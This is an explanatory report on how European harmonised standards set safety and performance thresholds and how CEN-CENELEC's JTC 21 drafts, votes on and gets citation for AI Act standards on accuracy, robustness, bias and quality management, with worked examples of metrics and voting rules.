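Suppose a second sensor would halve an already tiny risk of air bubbles and add 300 euros to the price of each pump. The maker could leave the sensor out under the standard alone by judging the original risk acceptable. But as CEN read the directives, neither that judgement nor the added price would justify leaving it out.

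Taken literally, this rule never lets a manufacturer stop adding safeguards, because a third sensor would reduce the risk a little further. Notified Bodies Recommendation Group (2017), a consensus paper from the organisations that assess devices, warned that such a strict interpretation might restrict patients' access to safe and affordable devices. Legislators had ruled out the manufacturer's threshold without setting another, so the assessors offered their own interpretation of "as far as possible".

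The 2017 medical device regulation, which replaced two of the directives, now defines reducing risks "as far as possible" as reducing them as far as possible without adversely affecting the balance of benefit and risk. A third sensor that caused frequent false alarms could fail that test. The standard has changed less. SIST (2020), the Slovenian edition, requires manufacturers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk but still specifies no acceptable levels. According to BSI, the Commission has cited this version, with a 2021 amendment, under the current regulations. Manufacturers therefore still write the criteria, but they must also meet the legal test.

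### Passwords in radio equipment

Since 1 August 2025, EU law has required many internet-connected radio products, such as home cameras and baby monitors, to meet cybersecurity requirements. According to BSI, a product must not harm the network, must protect personal data and privacy, and must support protection from fraud. CEN and CENELEC wrote the three parts of EN 18031 to specify these requirements in detail.

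*Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/138* cited the standards on 28 January 2025, but with restrictions. The best known concerns two clauses that allow a product to let its user go without a password. If a manufacturer uses that option, the standard gives no presumption of conformity with the legal requirement concerned. The restriction doesn't affect a manufacturer that doesn't use the option, according to a guide on digital.gob.es, a Spanish government site.

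A restriction does not change the text of a standard, because the European Commission cannot rewrite it. When the Commission cites standards under the radio equipment directive, it states that the directive grants the presumption of conformity for those standards "or parts thereof". The Commission can therefore accept most of a standard and withhold legal effect from the rest. A manufacturer that relies on the excluded part is, on that point, in the same position as one that followed no standard.

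For radio equipment, this also changes who checks the product. Think WIoT's *New Cybersecurity Rules for Radio Equipment*, a trade-press article, explains that manufacturers can use the standards to declare conformity themselves if they observe the restrictions, but otherwise need a notified body. A camera maker whose customers can skip the password can make it compulsory and assess the camera itself, which is presumably the kind of change most firms will choose. It can also keep the option and try to convince a notified body that another measure, such as a button the owner must press on the camera, protects the video equally well.

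The Commission also withheld the presumption for certain toys and childcare products if applying the standard does not ensure that parents can control access. Ezurio's *Understanding EU Commission Implementation of Decision (EU) 2025/138* reproduces another restriction, which removes the presumption for one set of assessment criteria in the part on fraud. CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, explains that the clause lists several ways to secure software updates, including digital signatures and access control, but none is enough alone for equipment that handles money. A manufacturer can avoid this restriction by demonstrating that its product exceeds the standard.

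The password restriction makes it obvious what a manufacturer should do. The restriction on updates establishes that the committee's criteria are too weak, but doesn't specify what would be strong enough. A power to refuse part of a standard is much more useful for removing a bad threshold than for setting a good one.

### The four arrangements compared

| Product | Who sets the method | Who sets the level | Who can override |
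|---|---|---|---|
| Toys (lead) | CEN, in EN 71-3 | EU legislators, in the law | The Commission by delegated act, unless Parliament or the Council objects |
| Machinery (safety controls) | ISO and CEN, in EN ISO 13849-1 | ISO and CEN define the classes; the manufacturer selects one | A committee writing a type-C standard; an authority that disputes the risk assessment |
| Medical devices (overall risk) | ISO and CEN prescribe the process; the manufacturer chooses the tests | The manufacturer, within the legal duty to reduce risk | Legislators; a notified body or authority that rejects the manufacturer's case |
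| Radio equipment (cybersecurity) | CEN and CENELEC, in EN 18031 | CEN and CENELEC, within the law's broad requirements | The Commission, by restricting the citation |

In all four cases, standards committees write the common method, but the limits are set in different ways. Even for lead, where the law controls the limit most tightly, the committee's choice of acid affects how strict that limit is in practice.

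### Which one AI accuracy resembles

As the AI Act stands, its approach to accuracy is closest to the one used for medical devices, because the provider sets its own thresholds and judges the remaining risk. Article 9 requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible". This could cause the same trouble as the wording in the device directives, because almost any model could be slightly more accurate with more data and testing. If the European AI standard lets the provider decide when to stop, the Commission may find, as it did in 2011, that following the standard doesn't fully satisfy the law.

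For all but the lowest-risk medical devices, a notified body generally examines at least part of the manufacturer's work before sale. The hiring firm would have much of the same discretion over acceptable risk as a device maker, but it assesses itself, so no outsider would read its reasons unless an authority later asked for them.

The radio equipment solution is also weaker for most AI because no outside body assesses it. Suppose the Commission cited an accuracy standard but excluded a clause that let providers skip testing on older people. A face recognition vendor that relied on the clause would need a notified body to assess that part. A hiring software vendor would lose the presumption of conformity on that point but would still assess itself, so it would have less reason than the camera maker to change its product.

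Machinery standards may be the best model. A general AI standard could define classes of error rate, and separate standards for hiring or credit scoring could assign each use to a class. The three judgments about machines carry over fairly well. For AI, they would be how badly a wrong decision harms someone, how many people the system judges, and whether those people can get a mistake corrected in time. Inspectors would then have a number to check, and no one would have to find a single number for every use. The "where justified" sentence in the Commission's request seems to allow this.

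The comparison with these products is weakest when it comes to what a limit would measure. The lead limit is based on IQ points, and a machine's performance level is based on failures that could injure someone, but harms to rights have no agreed unit. For example, two hiring programs might each be tested on 500 qualified women and 500 qualified men. Program A wrongly rejects 30 women and 30 men, while Program B wrongly rejects 30 women and 10 men. B makes fewer mistakes and treats neither group worse than A does, yet it is three times as likely to reject a qualified woman as a qualified man. More testing won't settle which program is better, because someone who cares mainly about the number of people wronged will prefer B, while someone who cares mainly about equal treatment may prefer A.

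Lead is also simpler because less of it is always better for the child, and the main argument against a stricter limit is cost. But with hiring software, as with the melanoma app, reducing one kind of error usually increases the other.

A numerical limit is still possible. In 1978 US agencies adopted a rule of thumb for hiring that treats a selection rate below four-fifths of the most successful group's rate as evidence of discrimination. Both this threshold and the 5 percent of lead exposure that EU law allots to toys are conventions, but toxicologists can estimate what a higher lead limit would do to children's intelligence. Nobody has a comparable estimate of how much worse three-quarters would be than four-fifths, so the hiring threshold depends more on the judgment of whoever sets it.

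The other weak point is that an AI system's performance can change after sale. The amount of lead in a doll stays roughly the same, and engineers can plan for a relay wearing out, but a hiring program can become less accurate even if nobody modifies it. If applicants start writing their applications with chatbots, a model the firm tested on older applications may rank the new ones badly, and the accuracy level stated in the instructions for use will then be wrong.

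Providers also update their models. The new toy regulation treats a digital change after sale as a substantial modification only if the manufacturer had not planned it and it makes the toy less safe. For systems that keep learning, the AI Act similarly exempts changes that the provider specified at the first assessment. This exemption is sensible for small, predictable updates, but it gives providers a reason to describe future changes broadly.

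Medical devices are again the closest precedent, because EN ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to keep reviewing experience with a device once it is in use, though that review has no fixed pass mark. For toys that need outside examination, the regulation requires the certificate to be reviewed at least every five years, which would be far too infrequent for software that a vendor updates every month. An accuracy limit for hiring software would need its own rule on how often the provider must repeat the test and whose applications it must use.

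## How a method enters a European AI standard

Suppose a test engineer has a way of checking software that ranks job applicants. She runs the software on several thousand old applications that experienced recruiters have already judged, and counts how many qualified applicants it rejects. The software fails if it rejects more than 5 percent of the qualified applicants in any age group. She has published the method and her employer uses it in-house, but neither gives it any standing in EU law. To gain that standing, the method has to go through CEN and CENELEC, where many people can change or delete the 5 percent limit.

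### Getting into a draft

JTC 21's working groups write the drafts. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026), experts can join a group only if a national standards body, or an organisation with observer status, appoints them. They serve "in a personal capacity" and do not formally represent their employer or country, but they should know their country's position because its standards body will later vote on the draft.

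In November 2025 Commission officials linked the long delays largely to a shortage of technical expertise, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), a bulletin on JTC 21's work for which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) provides the secretariat. StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements to the CEN/CLC JTC 21* invited experts on those subjects to join. An expert who brings a finished test and a proposed threshold is therefore likely to have some influence, because editing an existing text is easier than drafting a new one.

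The method also needs a project, which CEN and CENELEC call a work item. At least five national members must commit to taking part in a new work item, and the Technical Board, which has one delegate per member, decides whether to approve it. On 30 September 2025 the Board stopped registering AI proposals that had no direct link to the Commission's request. ETUC reports that the pause lasts until the requested standards have been through public enquiry and the working groups have dealt with the comments. A separate standard for hiring tests would probably have to wait until then.

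The remaining option is an existing project, such as the planned standard on accuracy. StandICT.eu lists that standard's scope as "not specific to any particular sector". The engineer's counting method could fit there, but a 5 percent limit for hiring would probably be too specific.

Starting a European project also stops national standards bodies from publishing a new national standard on the same subject without the Technical Board's permission, with a few exceptions. If JTC 21 takes up the engineer's test and then spends three years debating the limit, the German standards body generally cannot publish its own standard during that time unless the Board agrees.

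### The international route

Before drafting a European text, CEN and CENELEC must check whether ISO or IEC, ISO's electrotechnical counterpart, has published a suitable text or could write one. Under the Vienna Agreement (between CEN and ISO) and the Frankfurt Agreement (between CENELEC and IEC), the European bodies can adopt a finished international standard, or let the international body lead the drafting while both sides vote on approval in parallel.

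JTC 21 uses both options. In November 2025 it opened an enquiry on directly adopting ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on AI management systems. ISO and IEC lead the projects on logging, evaluating language systems and statistical tests of the robustness of neural networks.

If the engineer's method goes this way, an international committee decides on the 5 percent limit. European countries vote through their national bodies, alongside countries well outside Europe. CEN and CENELEC can still change, add or delete content in the European version through a "common modification", but they may be reluctant to alter a text that manufacturers around the world share. CEN made no such modification to the medical device standard EN ISO 14971. ISO and IEC also carry out the periodic reviews of standards that Europe adopts from them, so an outdated limit would normally stay in place until they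 review it.

International committees have no particular reason to follow the wording of an EU law. ISO/IEC 42001 does not cover all of the AI Act's quality management requirements, so JTC 21 also wrote EN 18286.

### Drafting and consensus

A numerical threshold is easiest to change in the working group. Any expert can propose lowering it from 5 percent to 3, or deleting it and requiring each provider to set its own. The convenor judges, with the group's agreement, whether there is consensus. The discussions can be long; in December 2025, the experts on risk management were finishing a review of more than 400 requests to reconsider points in their draft.

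Commission officials attend as observers. The European Commission told the Ombudsman that they neither draft nor vote, but experts have good reason to listen to them because the Commission later decides whether to cite the standard. In late 2025 the Commission listed improvements that the cybersecurity draft needed before it could give a presumption of conformity, and the drafting team began a comprehensive rewrite. If officials thought an accuracy limit was too lax, the drafters could likewise remove it without a vote.

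The draft then goes to JTC 21, where each country has one delegation. The chair must first seek unanimity and then consensus. CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote*, a guide to voting practice, defines unanimity as the absence of negative votes. Consensus is general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". It also requires an effort to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments.

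Suppose 20 delegations discuss the 5 percent limit. If all 20 accept it, they are unanimous. If one objects but drops its objection after hearing the reasons, there is still consensus. If 17 accept the limit and 3 keep opposing it because trade unions in their countries consider it far too lax, there is a large majority but arguably no consensus, since unions are an important interest in hiring.

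Counting delegations cannot show whether there is consensus, because the definition refers to interests, not countries. Under the regulations, the chair judges which interests are important and which issues are substantial. JTC 21 must try to reach consensus, but if that proves impossible "despite all efforts and in case of doubt", it may decide by a majority of its members and record the opposition. The 17 delegations could therefore send the 5 percent limit forward over the unions' objection.

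### Enquiry, comments and the formal vote

In the public enquiry, the draft goes to all the national bodies for 12 weeks, and a member can ask for 4 more. Anyone in a member country can comment through its national body without belonging to it, though some countries close their consultations early. Each national body also votes on the draft, and its vote should reflect the balance of opinion among industry, authorities and civil society in its country.

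JTC 21 then decides what to do with each comment. It can delegate this to a working group but must formally approve the result. This is the last good opportunity to change a threshold. A consumer group might ask for a limit of 2 percent and a software vendor for no limit, and either could succeed.

The formal vote on the final text lasts 8 weeks. National bodies can approve, reject or abstain, but they cannot amend the text, and their technical comments are held until the next revision. A country that objects only to the 5 percent figure cannot vote against it without voting against the whole standard.

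CEN also expects members to vote consistently, so the threshold is close to fixed by the final vote. A country that approved the draft at enquiry should reject the final version only if the text has changed substantially, or if an assessor has warned that the Commission may not cite it. If a draft fails because a country broke this policy, the committee's secretary contacts that country to discuss whether it should change its vote.

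After a positive vote, normally only editorial corrections are possible. In exceptional cases, the Technical Board can approve a limited technical change to prevent a "deficient standard". National bodies then publish the text as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting ones, normally within six months. A review must follow within five years.

None of these steps requires anyone to test the method. The engineer's colleagues may ask whether her recruiters judged the old applications fairly, or whether another laboratory would get the same result, but the regulations allow a draft to proceed even if nobody asks.

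### How the votes are counted

Either CEN or CENELEC runs the vote on each JTC 21 project. CEN ran it for EN 18286. Under CEN's rule, a requested standard needs at least 55 percent of the votes cast, and the countries in favour must also have at least 65 percent of the population of all the countries that voted:

$$\frac{P_{\text{yes}}}{P_{\text{yes}} + P_{\text{no}}} \ge 0.65$$

Here $P_{\text{yes}}$ and $P_{\text{no}}$ are the total populations of the countries voting for and against. Abstentions count on neither side. CENELEC's version requires a simple majority of votes and 71 percent of fixed national weights.

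CEN counts the votes twice, once for all 34 members and once for the 29 from the European Economic Area (the EU countries, Norway and Iceland). The other five members are Türkiye, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Serbia and North Macedonia. CEN's *Voting policy* explains that counting twice complies with a 2022 EU regulation. CEN-CENELEC (2023) applied the double count to decisions launched from 10 July 2023.

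In this invented tally, everyone votes on the standard with the 5 percent limit, and only Germany, France and Austria reject it:

| | All 34 members | 29 EEA members |
|---|---|---|
| Countries in favour | 31 (91%) | 26 (90%) |
| Population in favour | 467 of 628 million (74.3%) | 295 of 456 million (64.7%) |
| Result | Pass | Fail |

Nine in ten countries support the standard, but it narrowly misses the population requirement in the EEA count. Because the full membership approves it and the EEA members do not, the result is "pending". The matter goes to the Technical Board, and if its members cannot reach consensus, the EEA members decide by another weighted vote. If the EEA members approve a standard and the full membership does not, it passes.

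If Austria had voted in favour, the EEA share would have been 66.7 percent and the standard would have passed despite opposition from the two most populous EU countries. But if Italy had then abstained, the share would have fallen to 61.7 percent. CEN asks members to abstain when they lack national agreement or expertise, so a country that abstains because it lacks AI specialists can change the result.

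### The Commission's requests

The May 2023 request came more than a year before the AI Act entered into force. In June 2025, the European Commission replaced it with one that matched the final law. The new request set the deadline of 31 August 2025 and expires on 28 February 2027.

CEN and CENELEC had no realistic chance of meeting that deadline. The Commission adopted the new request on 23 June, ten weeks before the deadline, and a public enquiry alone takes twelve weeks. The first requested draft did not reach that stage until the end of October.

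### The October 2025 measures

At a meeting on 14–16 October 2025, the Technical Boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures meant to make the main AI standards available by the end of 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, a small group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then send them to the full working groups "for information and final comments". The Boards also allowed a draft to be published without a formal vote if it received a positive vote at enquiry.

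The ordinary rules let a committee skip the formal vote only if it has accepted no technical changes after the enquiry. Under the emergency measure, CEN and CENELEC would publish first and deal with the comments in the next version. If a consumer group showed during the enquiry that the 5 percent limit was too lax, the published standard would still contain that limit. The Commission could then cite that version, and providers could rely on it until a corrected version replaced it.

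The people leading several of the AI projects objected in a letter that month. MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025) reports that they called for a return to consensus-building and thought that using handpicked drafters violated the organisations' own rules and the core principles of standardisation. CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a law firm's summary, adds that committee members warned of serious unintended consequences. It notes that the fast-tracked drafts cover trustworthiness, datasets and bias, the subjects where consensus was proving difficult.

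CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were exceptional and temporary, that they had consulted the EU-funded stakeholder organisations, and that every draft would still go to its working group and to public enquiry. JTC 21's chair also prepared an implementation plan to take the experts' concerns into account.

Countries can still vote to reject a draft at enquiry, and under CEN's guidance they should approve one only if they could accept it without their proposed changes. But the vote doesn't fully answer the objection. Under CEN's guide, consensus must first exist in the working group, and a group that receives a nearly finished text for final comments has much less opportunity to build it. An expert who could once have argued for months over the 5 percent figure may now get one round of comments before her country has to accept or reject the whole document.

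It is less clear whether the measures broke the rules. The regulations give the Technical Board power over "working procedures", a broad term. But they also set a condition for when a committee may skip the formal vote, and publishing despite unresolved technical comments fits badly with it.

### EN 18286 from draft to citation

EN 18286 is the only requested AI standard that has completed the whole process. The working group unanimously agreed on the draft on 14 October 2025, the day the Boards' meeting began. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a catalogue entry, records that the enquiry opened on 30 October. It closed twelve weeks later, on 22 January 2026.

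CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a later catalogue entry, shows that the standard went to a formal approval vote, which closed on 11 June 2026, instead of taking the shortened route. If that vote lasted the usual eight weeks, the committee had about twelve weeks to deal with the comments. Digital Policy Alert dates the standard's adoption to 12 July, and CEN and CENELEC announced its publication that month. The Commission cited it on 14 October in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, just under a year after the enquiry opened.

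The draft's scope covered the "definition, implementation, maintenance and improvement" of a quality management system for organisations that provide AI systems. The final scope drops "improvement" and adds that the document is primarily for organisations that supply high-risk systems, in any sector. The draft also required providers to "continually improve" their systems, and removing the word from the scope does not prove that this duty is gone. But the change suggests that the drafters moved closer to what the Act requires, since ordinary management standards promote improvement for its own sake.

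Annex ZA of EN 18286 links the standard's clauses to the AI Act. CEN-CENELEC names Article 17, on quality management, as the main article concerned. The draft's clauses on data management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents correspond to items that Article 17 requires a quality management system to include. However, in its 2025 request, the Commission describes the presumption of conformity as applying to the essential requirements in Articles 9 to 15, which do not include Article 17. Lawyers may therefore disagree about what a provider gains by following the standard.

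EN 18286 sets no performance threshold. The draft defines quality as meeting regulatory requirements and lets the provider set its own "quality objectives", which must be measurable. For each essential requirement, including accuracy, the provider chooses how to show compliance. It can use cited harmonised standards, common specifications, other standards or a technical solution of its own. The draft gives the example of a maker of AI fall detectors that develops its solution in-house after a thorough risk assessment.

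The hiring firm could therefore adopt the engineer's test, set any limit it liked, and document that choice in a quality system that follows EN 18286. An auditor could check that the firm had made the choice in an orderly way, but the standard would not help the auditor decide whether wrongly rejecting 5 percent of qualified applicants was acceptable.

The draft did contain some ideas relevant to limits. It took its definitions of harm, risk and severity from JTC 21's risk management standard, which was then only a working draft. The severity of a risk to fundamental rights, for instance, depends partly on how many people it affects, whether anyone can undo the harm and whether the people are under 18. One draft can thus adopt another's definitions before the public can comment on them.

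### Where the other standards stand

Under the December 2025 timetable, a combined draft on accuracy and robustness was due to enter public enquiry on 11 February 2026. Instead, JTC 21 split its trustworthiness standard into smaller parts. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, lists logging, transparency and human oversight as separate parts in July 2026, with no part for accuracy or robustness. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a German project page, dates the start of a new accuracy project to 4 August 2026. A separate robustness project began the same day.

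DIN's catalogue lists a draft of part 2, dated January 2027, under the old title "Accuracy and robustness", but the abstract describes a standard on transparency. Anyone searching by title would conclude that the accuracy standard is much further along than it is.

The accuracy standard has little time left. EN 18286 took 349 days from the start of its enquiry to citation. At that pace, an accuracy draft would have to enter enquiry by 18 December 2026 for the Commission to cite it before the high-risk rules start to apply to hiring software on 2 December 2027. The Commission's request would expire long before then, so the Commission would presumably have to extend or replace it.

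Skipping the formal vote would save considerable time. For EN 18286, comment resolution and the vote together took 20 weeks. Without them, the accuracy draft could enter enquiry as late as early May 2027. The committee will therefore be under most pressure to skip the vote on the standard where a threshold matters most, and where a bad one would do the most damage if it couldn't be corrected until the next version.

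The table shows the latest stage found for each of the other main requested standards and the international projects that support them. Dates for Germany refer to the national consultation.

| Standard | Subject | Latest stage found | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | German enquiry from 11 September to 11 November 2026 | DIN |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Submitted to enquiry on 28 May 2026 | CEN |
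| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | German draft edition dated January 2027 | DIN |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | German enquiry until 7 October 2026 | DIN |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | Project started on 4 August 2026 | DIN |
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | Project started on 4 August 2026 | DIN |
| prEN 18281 | Evaluation of computer vision | In development, July 2026 | Portail Qualité |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Submitted to enquiry on 7 May 2026 | CEN |
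| prEN 18283 | Bias | In development, July 2026 | Portail Qualité |
| prEN 18284 | Datasets | In development, July 2026 | Portail Qualité |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | In development, July 2026 | Portail Qualité |
| ISO/IEC 23282 | Evaluation of language systems | In development, July 2026 | Portail Qualité |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging | In development, July 2026 | Portail Qualité |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Statistical tests of robustness | International ballot open, December 2025 | ETUC |

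## Which accuracy, robustness and bias tests are in the drafts, and who has validated them

The draft AI standards name dozens of metrics, but their public text sets no pass mark. The hiring firm's metric is among them. CEN's draft on language systems lists "precision at K" for ranking tasks, which is the share of the top K results that are correct. If K is ten and the recruiter's choices count as correct, this is the 80 percent overlap that the firm measured. Listing the metric doesn't show that agreeing with a recruiter is a good sign of finding suitable applicants, and there is no public record of JTC 21 asking anyone to test this.

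### Accuracy and robustness

The draft that matters most to the firm isn't public. ETUC reported that in January 2026 a JTC 21 working group reviewed the remaining objections to prEN 18229-2, which then covered both accuracy and robustness, and prepared to send it to the Commission. That text was later split into part 4 on accuracy and part 5 on robustness. According to StandICT.eu's scope statement, part 4 covers "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance for accuracy" in any sector. The statement lists no metrics. For part 5, DIN gives little more than a title and a starting date.

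Two related drafts suggest that providers will set their own thresholds. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), the enquiry draft of EN 18286, requires providers to write test plans with "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting results. The provider chooses those limits. CEN's risk management draft of May 2026 requires objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The medical device standard EN ISO 14971 takes the same approach. A firm that follows both drafts will usually have to write down a number, but neither draft specifies how strict it must be. The accuracy standard could still add limits for particular uses, though this is unlikely because it covers all sectors.

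For robustness, the committee can build on the ISO/IEC 24029 series, which covers neural networks. The first part is an overview, and its European edition is CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023). It is a technical report, so it contains no requirements. Another part, on statistical methods, was in its final international ballot until 27 April 2026, according to ETUC.

A statistical test of face verification software might involve darkening thousands of photos by random amounts and measuring how far the match rate falls. With a formal method, which another part of the series covers, testers try to prove that no darkening of up to, say, 20 percent can change the result for a given photo. The proof gives a stronger guarantee but is practical only for fairly small networks and simple changes. With either method, someone still has to choose and justify the range of darkening and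 decide how large a fall is acceptable. In its 2024 brief, the JRC expected that standards might not be able to prescribe how to measure robustness for every system, and wanted them to specify the conditions under which providers must test it.

### Computer vision

Of the drafts, prEN 18281, on computer vision, has the fullest public text. CEN sent it to enquiry in March 2026. It has 39 clauses that each define one or more metrics, from plain accuracy to measures of how well software follows a moving object. CEN's free preview includes the first third of these definitions, but not the later clause that matches metrics to tasks such as detecting or outlining objects.

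For the most basic metrics, including precision and recall, the draft refers to ISO/IEC 4213, an international document on measuring AI performance. The draft lists the 2022 edition as its binding reference, but the clauses it cites belong to a new edition that was still in development in July 2026. The AI Standards Hub catalogue page *ISO/IEC CD TR 42106* describes the new edition as covering classification, regression, clustering and recommendation. Most of the other metrics come from computer vision research.

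The draft does contain thresholds, but they determine what counts as a correct answer rather than whether a product passes. Suppose software draws boxes around pedestrians in a video. To decide whether a box has found a pedestrian, the tester divides the area that the drawn box and the true box share by the total area they cover. If the boxes are the same size and the drawn one is a third of its width too far to the side, the result is exactly 0.5, which the draft gives as the typical threshold for a match. The tester then calculates detection accuracy:

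$$\text{DetA} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN + FP}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of pedestrians found, $FN$ the number missed and $FP$ the number of boxes that match no pedestrian. In an example with 100 pedestrians and one box for each, 80 boxes overlap their pedestrian by at least 0.5 and another 10 by between 0.4 and 0.5. With a matching threshold of 0.5, the software scores 80/120, or 67 percent. At 0.4, it scores 90/110, or 82 percent. If a law required 75 percent detection accuracy without fixing the matching threshold, the tester could therefore decide whether this software passes by choosing the threshold.

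The expected calibration error has the same weakness. It measures whether software is right as often as its stated confidence suggests. The tester sorts the predictions into $M$ equally spaced bins by confidence and computes:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in a bin, $n$ is the total number of predictions, and the last part is the gap between accuracy and average confidence within the bin. Suppose the software gives half its answers with 60 percent confidence and gets 80 percent of them right, and gives the other half with 90 percent confidence and gets 70 percent right. With two bins, all the answers fall in the upper one, where average confidence and accuracy are both 75 percent, so the error is zero. With ten bins, the error is 20 percentage points. The draft's instruction to state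 the number of bins is in a note, and notes in standards are not normally binding.

At least one formula seems to be wrong. The Fréchet inception distance compares two sets of images using features that a neural network extracts from them. It is best known as a test of image generators, but CEN's draft also mentions using it to check whether the images a system meets in operation differ from those it learned from. The usual formula is:

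$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1 \Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of the features in each set and $\Sigma$ describes their spread. The draft's version lacks the square in the first term and the factor of 2 in the second. For two identical sets with a single feature whose variance is 4, the usual formula gives 4 + 4 − 8 = 0. The draft's formula gives 4 + 4 − 4 = 4, although the draft states that identical sets have a distance of zero. Another clause has a sentence about combining "X key types of errors", where the X should be a number. Commenters in the public enquiry will probably catch both mistakes, but the first suggests that nobody had run the formulas as written before the draft went out to 34 countries.

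The draft is stricter about calculation than about data. It requires that the computation of every metric "shall be fully reproducible", but only recommends that test datasets "should" be statistically representative of real operating conditions. The closing clause on resources, which covers the size and diversity of test data, takes up less than a page. It refers readers to prEN 18284 for more on datasets, so how strictly test data is controlled depends largely on that standard.

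The task clause will also include typical ranges of values for each metric, as information rather than as pass marks. An inspector with no other number may start to treat these ranges as a norm. A typical score shows what products achieve, which may be much worse than what the people affected need.

### Language systems

Only the contents list of the draft of ISO/IEC 23282, on language systems, is freely available. The draft runs to 117 pages and covers tasks from speech recognition to summarising documents and generating computer code. It lists automated metrics and methods for collecting human ratings, such as the mean opinion score, the average of the marks given by listeners or readers. No clause title refers to a pass mark. As with the vision draft, the requirements on test data fit on a single page.

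Many of the automated metrics compare the software's text with a human-written reference. Word error rate is the number of words someone would have to change, add or delete to match the reference, divided by the number of words in the reference. Suppose the reference is "The patient must not take this medicine". One system writes "drug" instead of "medicine", and another writes "now" instead of "not". Both have an error rate of 14 percent (one word in seven), although only the second error reverses the instruction, which could kill the patient.

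Newer metrics on the list, such as COMET, use a neural network trained on human ratings of translations. They can treat "drug" as a harmless change, but the score depends on which version of the network the tester uses. If a standard names such a metric without fixing the version, the scoring could change while the threshold stays the same.

Translation researchers have checked these metrics more thoroughly than most. In a regular competition, automated metrics and human experts score the same translations, and the organisers calculate how well the scores agree. In *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task*, Freitag, Rei and colleagues (2022) advised researchers to stop using BLEU, an older metric that counts shared word sequences, because neural metrics agreed better with human judgments. The draft lists both BLEU and COMET, a neural metric. There may be good reasons to keep BLEU, which takes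 little compute and is easy to repeat, but a provider should not be able to choose it merely because its product scores better on it. Whether the draft prevents this depends on its rules for selecting metrics, which aren't public.

### Bias and data quality

Only the scope of the bias standard, prEN 18283, is freely available. StandICT.eu's *AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* describes the standard as covering the assessment and treatment of bias from data or algorithm design, but mentions no metric. The planned German edition of CEN's draft was dated November 2026.

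The scope covers only bias that the provider and deployer did not want, "according to their specification of the AI system". This limit is understandable, because every ranking favours some applicants over others and an engineer needs to know which differences are mistakes. But suppose the hiring firm deliberately favours applicants who live within five kilometres, and this excludes most members of an ethnic minority. The firm specified the distance rule, so it could argue that the resulting bias is outside the standard. The scope also refers to the context of the AI Act, which protects fundamental rights, so a regulator could reply that a provider's specification cannot exempt it from discrimination law. The final text should state whether the standard covers bias that results from a specified rule.

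The most likely source of metrics is ISO/IEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), a technical report that sets out several measures of fairness. These include demographic parity, where the software selects the same share of each group, and equality of opportunity, where it selects the same share of the qualified people in each group. If 60 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men are qualified, software that selects exactly the qualified applicants satisfies equality of opportunity but misses demographic parity by 20 percentage points. A standard could require providers to report both, but a provider that must pass a test needs to know which measure it will be judged on. *Standardised bias?*, an article in *Internet Policy Review*, describes the state of the art in detecting and reducing bias as "far from settled".

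The scope of the dataset standard, prEN 18284, includes "metrics and methodology" for a dataset's representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI*. The formulas and any limits are not public. The committee could draw on ISO/IEC 5259, a published international series on data quality. According to CEN-CENELEC's draft of EN 18286, the dataset standard makes binding references to the bias standard, so a delay to the bias standard could also hold up the dataset standard.

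The correctness of the test data directly affects whether software meets an accuracy limit. Suppose the recruiters who judged the old applications were wrong about 4 percent of them. Perfect software would disagree with the recruiters on those applications, so its measured error rate would be 4 percent. It would fail a limit of 3 percent, while software that copied the recruiters' mistakes would pass.

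The public record on each draft is as follows:

| Draft | Subject | Tests named in public text | Known or likely origin | Level fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | None | Not public | Not public |
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | None | Probably ISO/IEC 24029 | Not public |
| prEN 18281 | Computer vision | 39 clauses of metrics | ISO/IEC 4213 and vision research | Not in the public part |
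| ISO/IEC 23282 | Language systems | Precision, BLEU, COMET, human ratings and others | Language research | None in the contents list |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | None | Probably ISO/IEC's 2021 report | Not public |
| prEN 18284 | Data quality | Four properties, without formulas | Probably ISO/IEC 5259 | Not public |

### What it takes to validate a test

Countries can approve a standard by vote, but showing that its tests work requires scientific validation. When the enquiry on EN 18286 ended in January 2026, the draft failed on both the number of countries in favour and their share of the population, and it drew 1,288 comments, as ETUC reported. The committee revised it, and by July it was a European standard. Consensus should work this way, and it suits a standard on company procedures, but a vote cannot establish whether a hiring test identifies good applicants.

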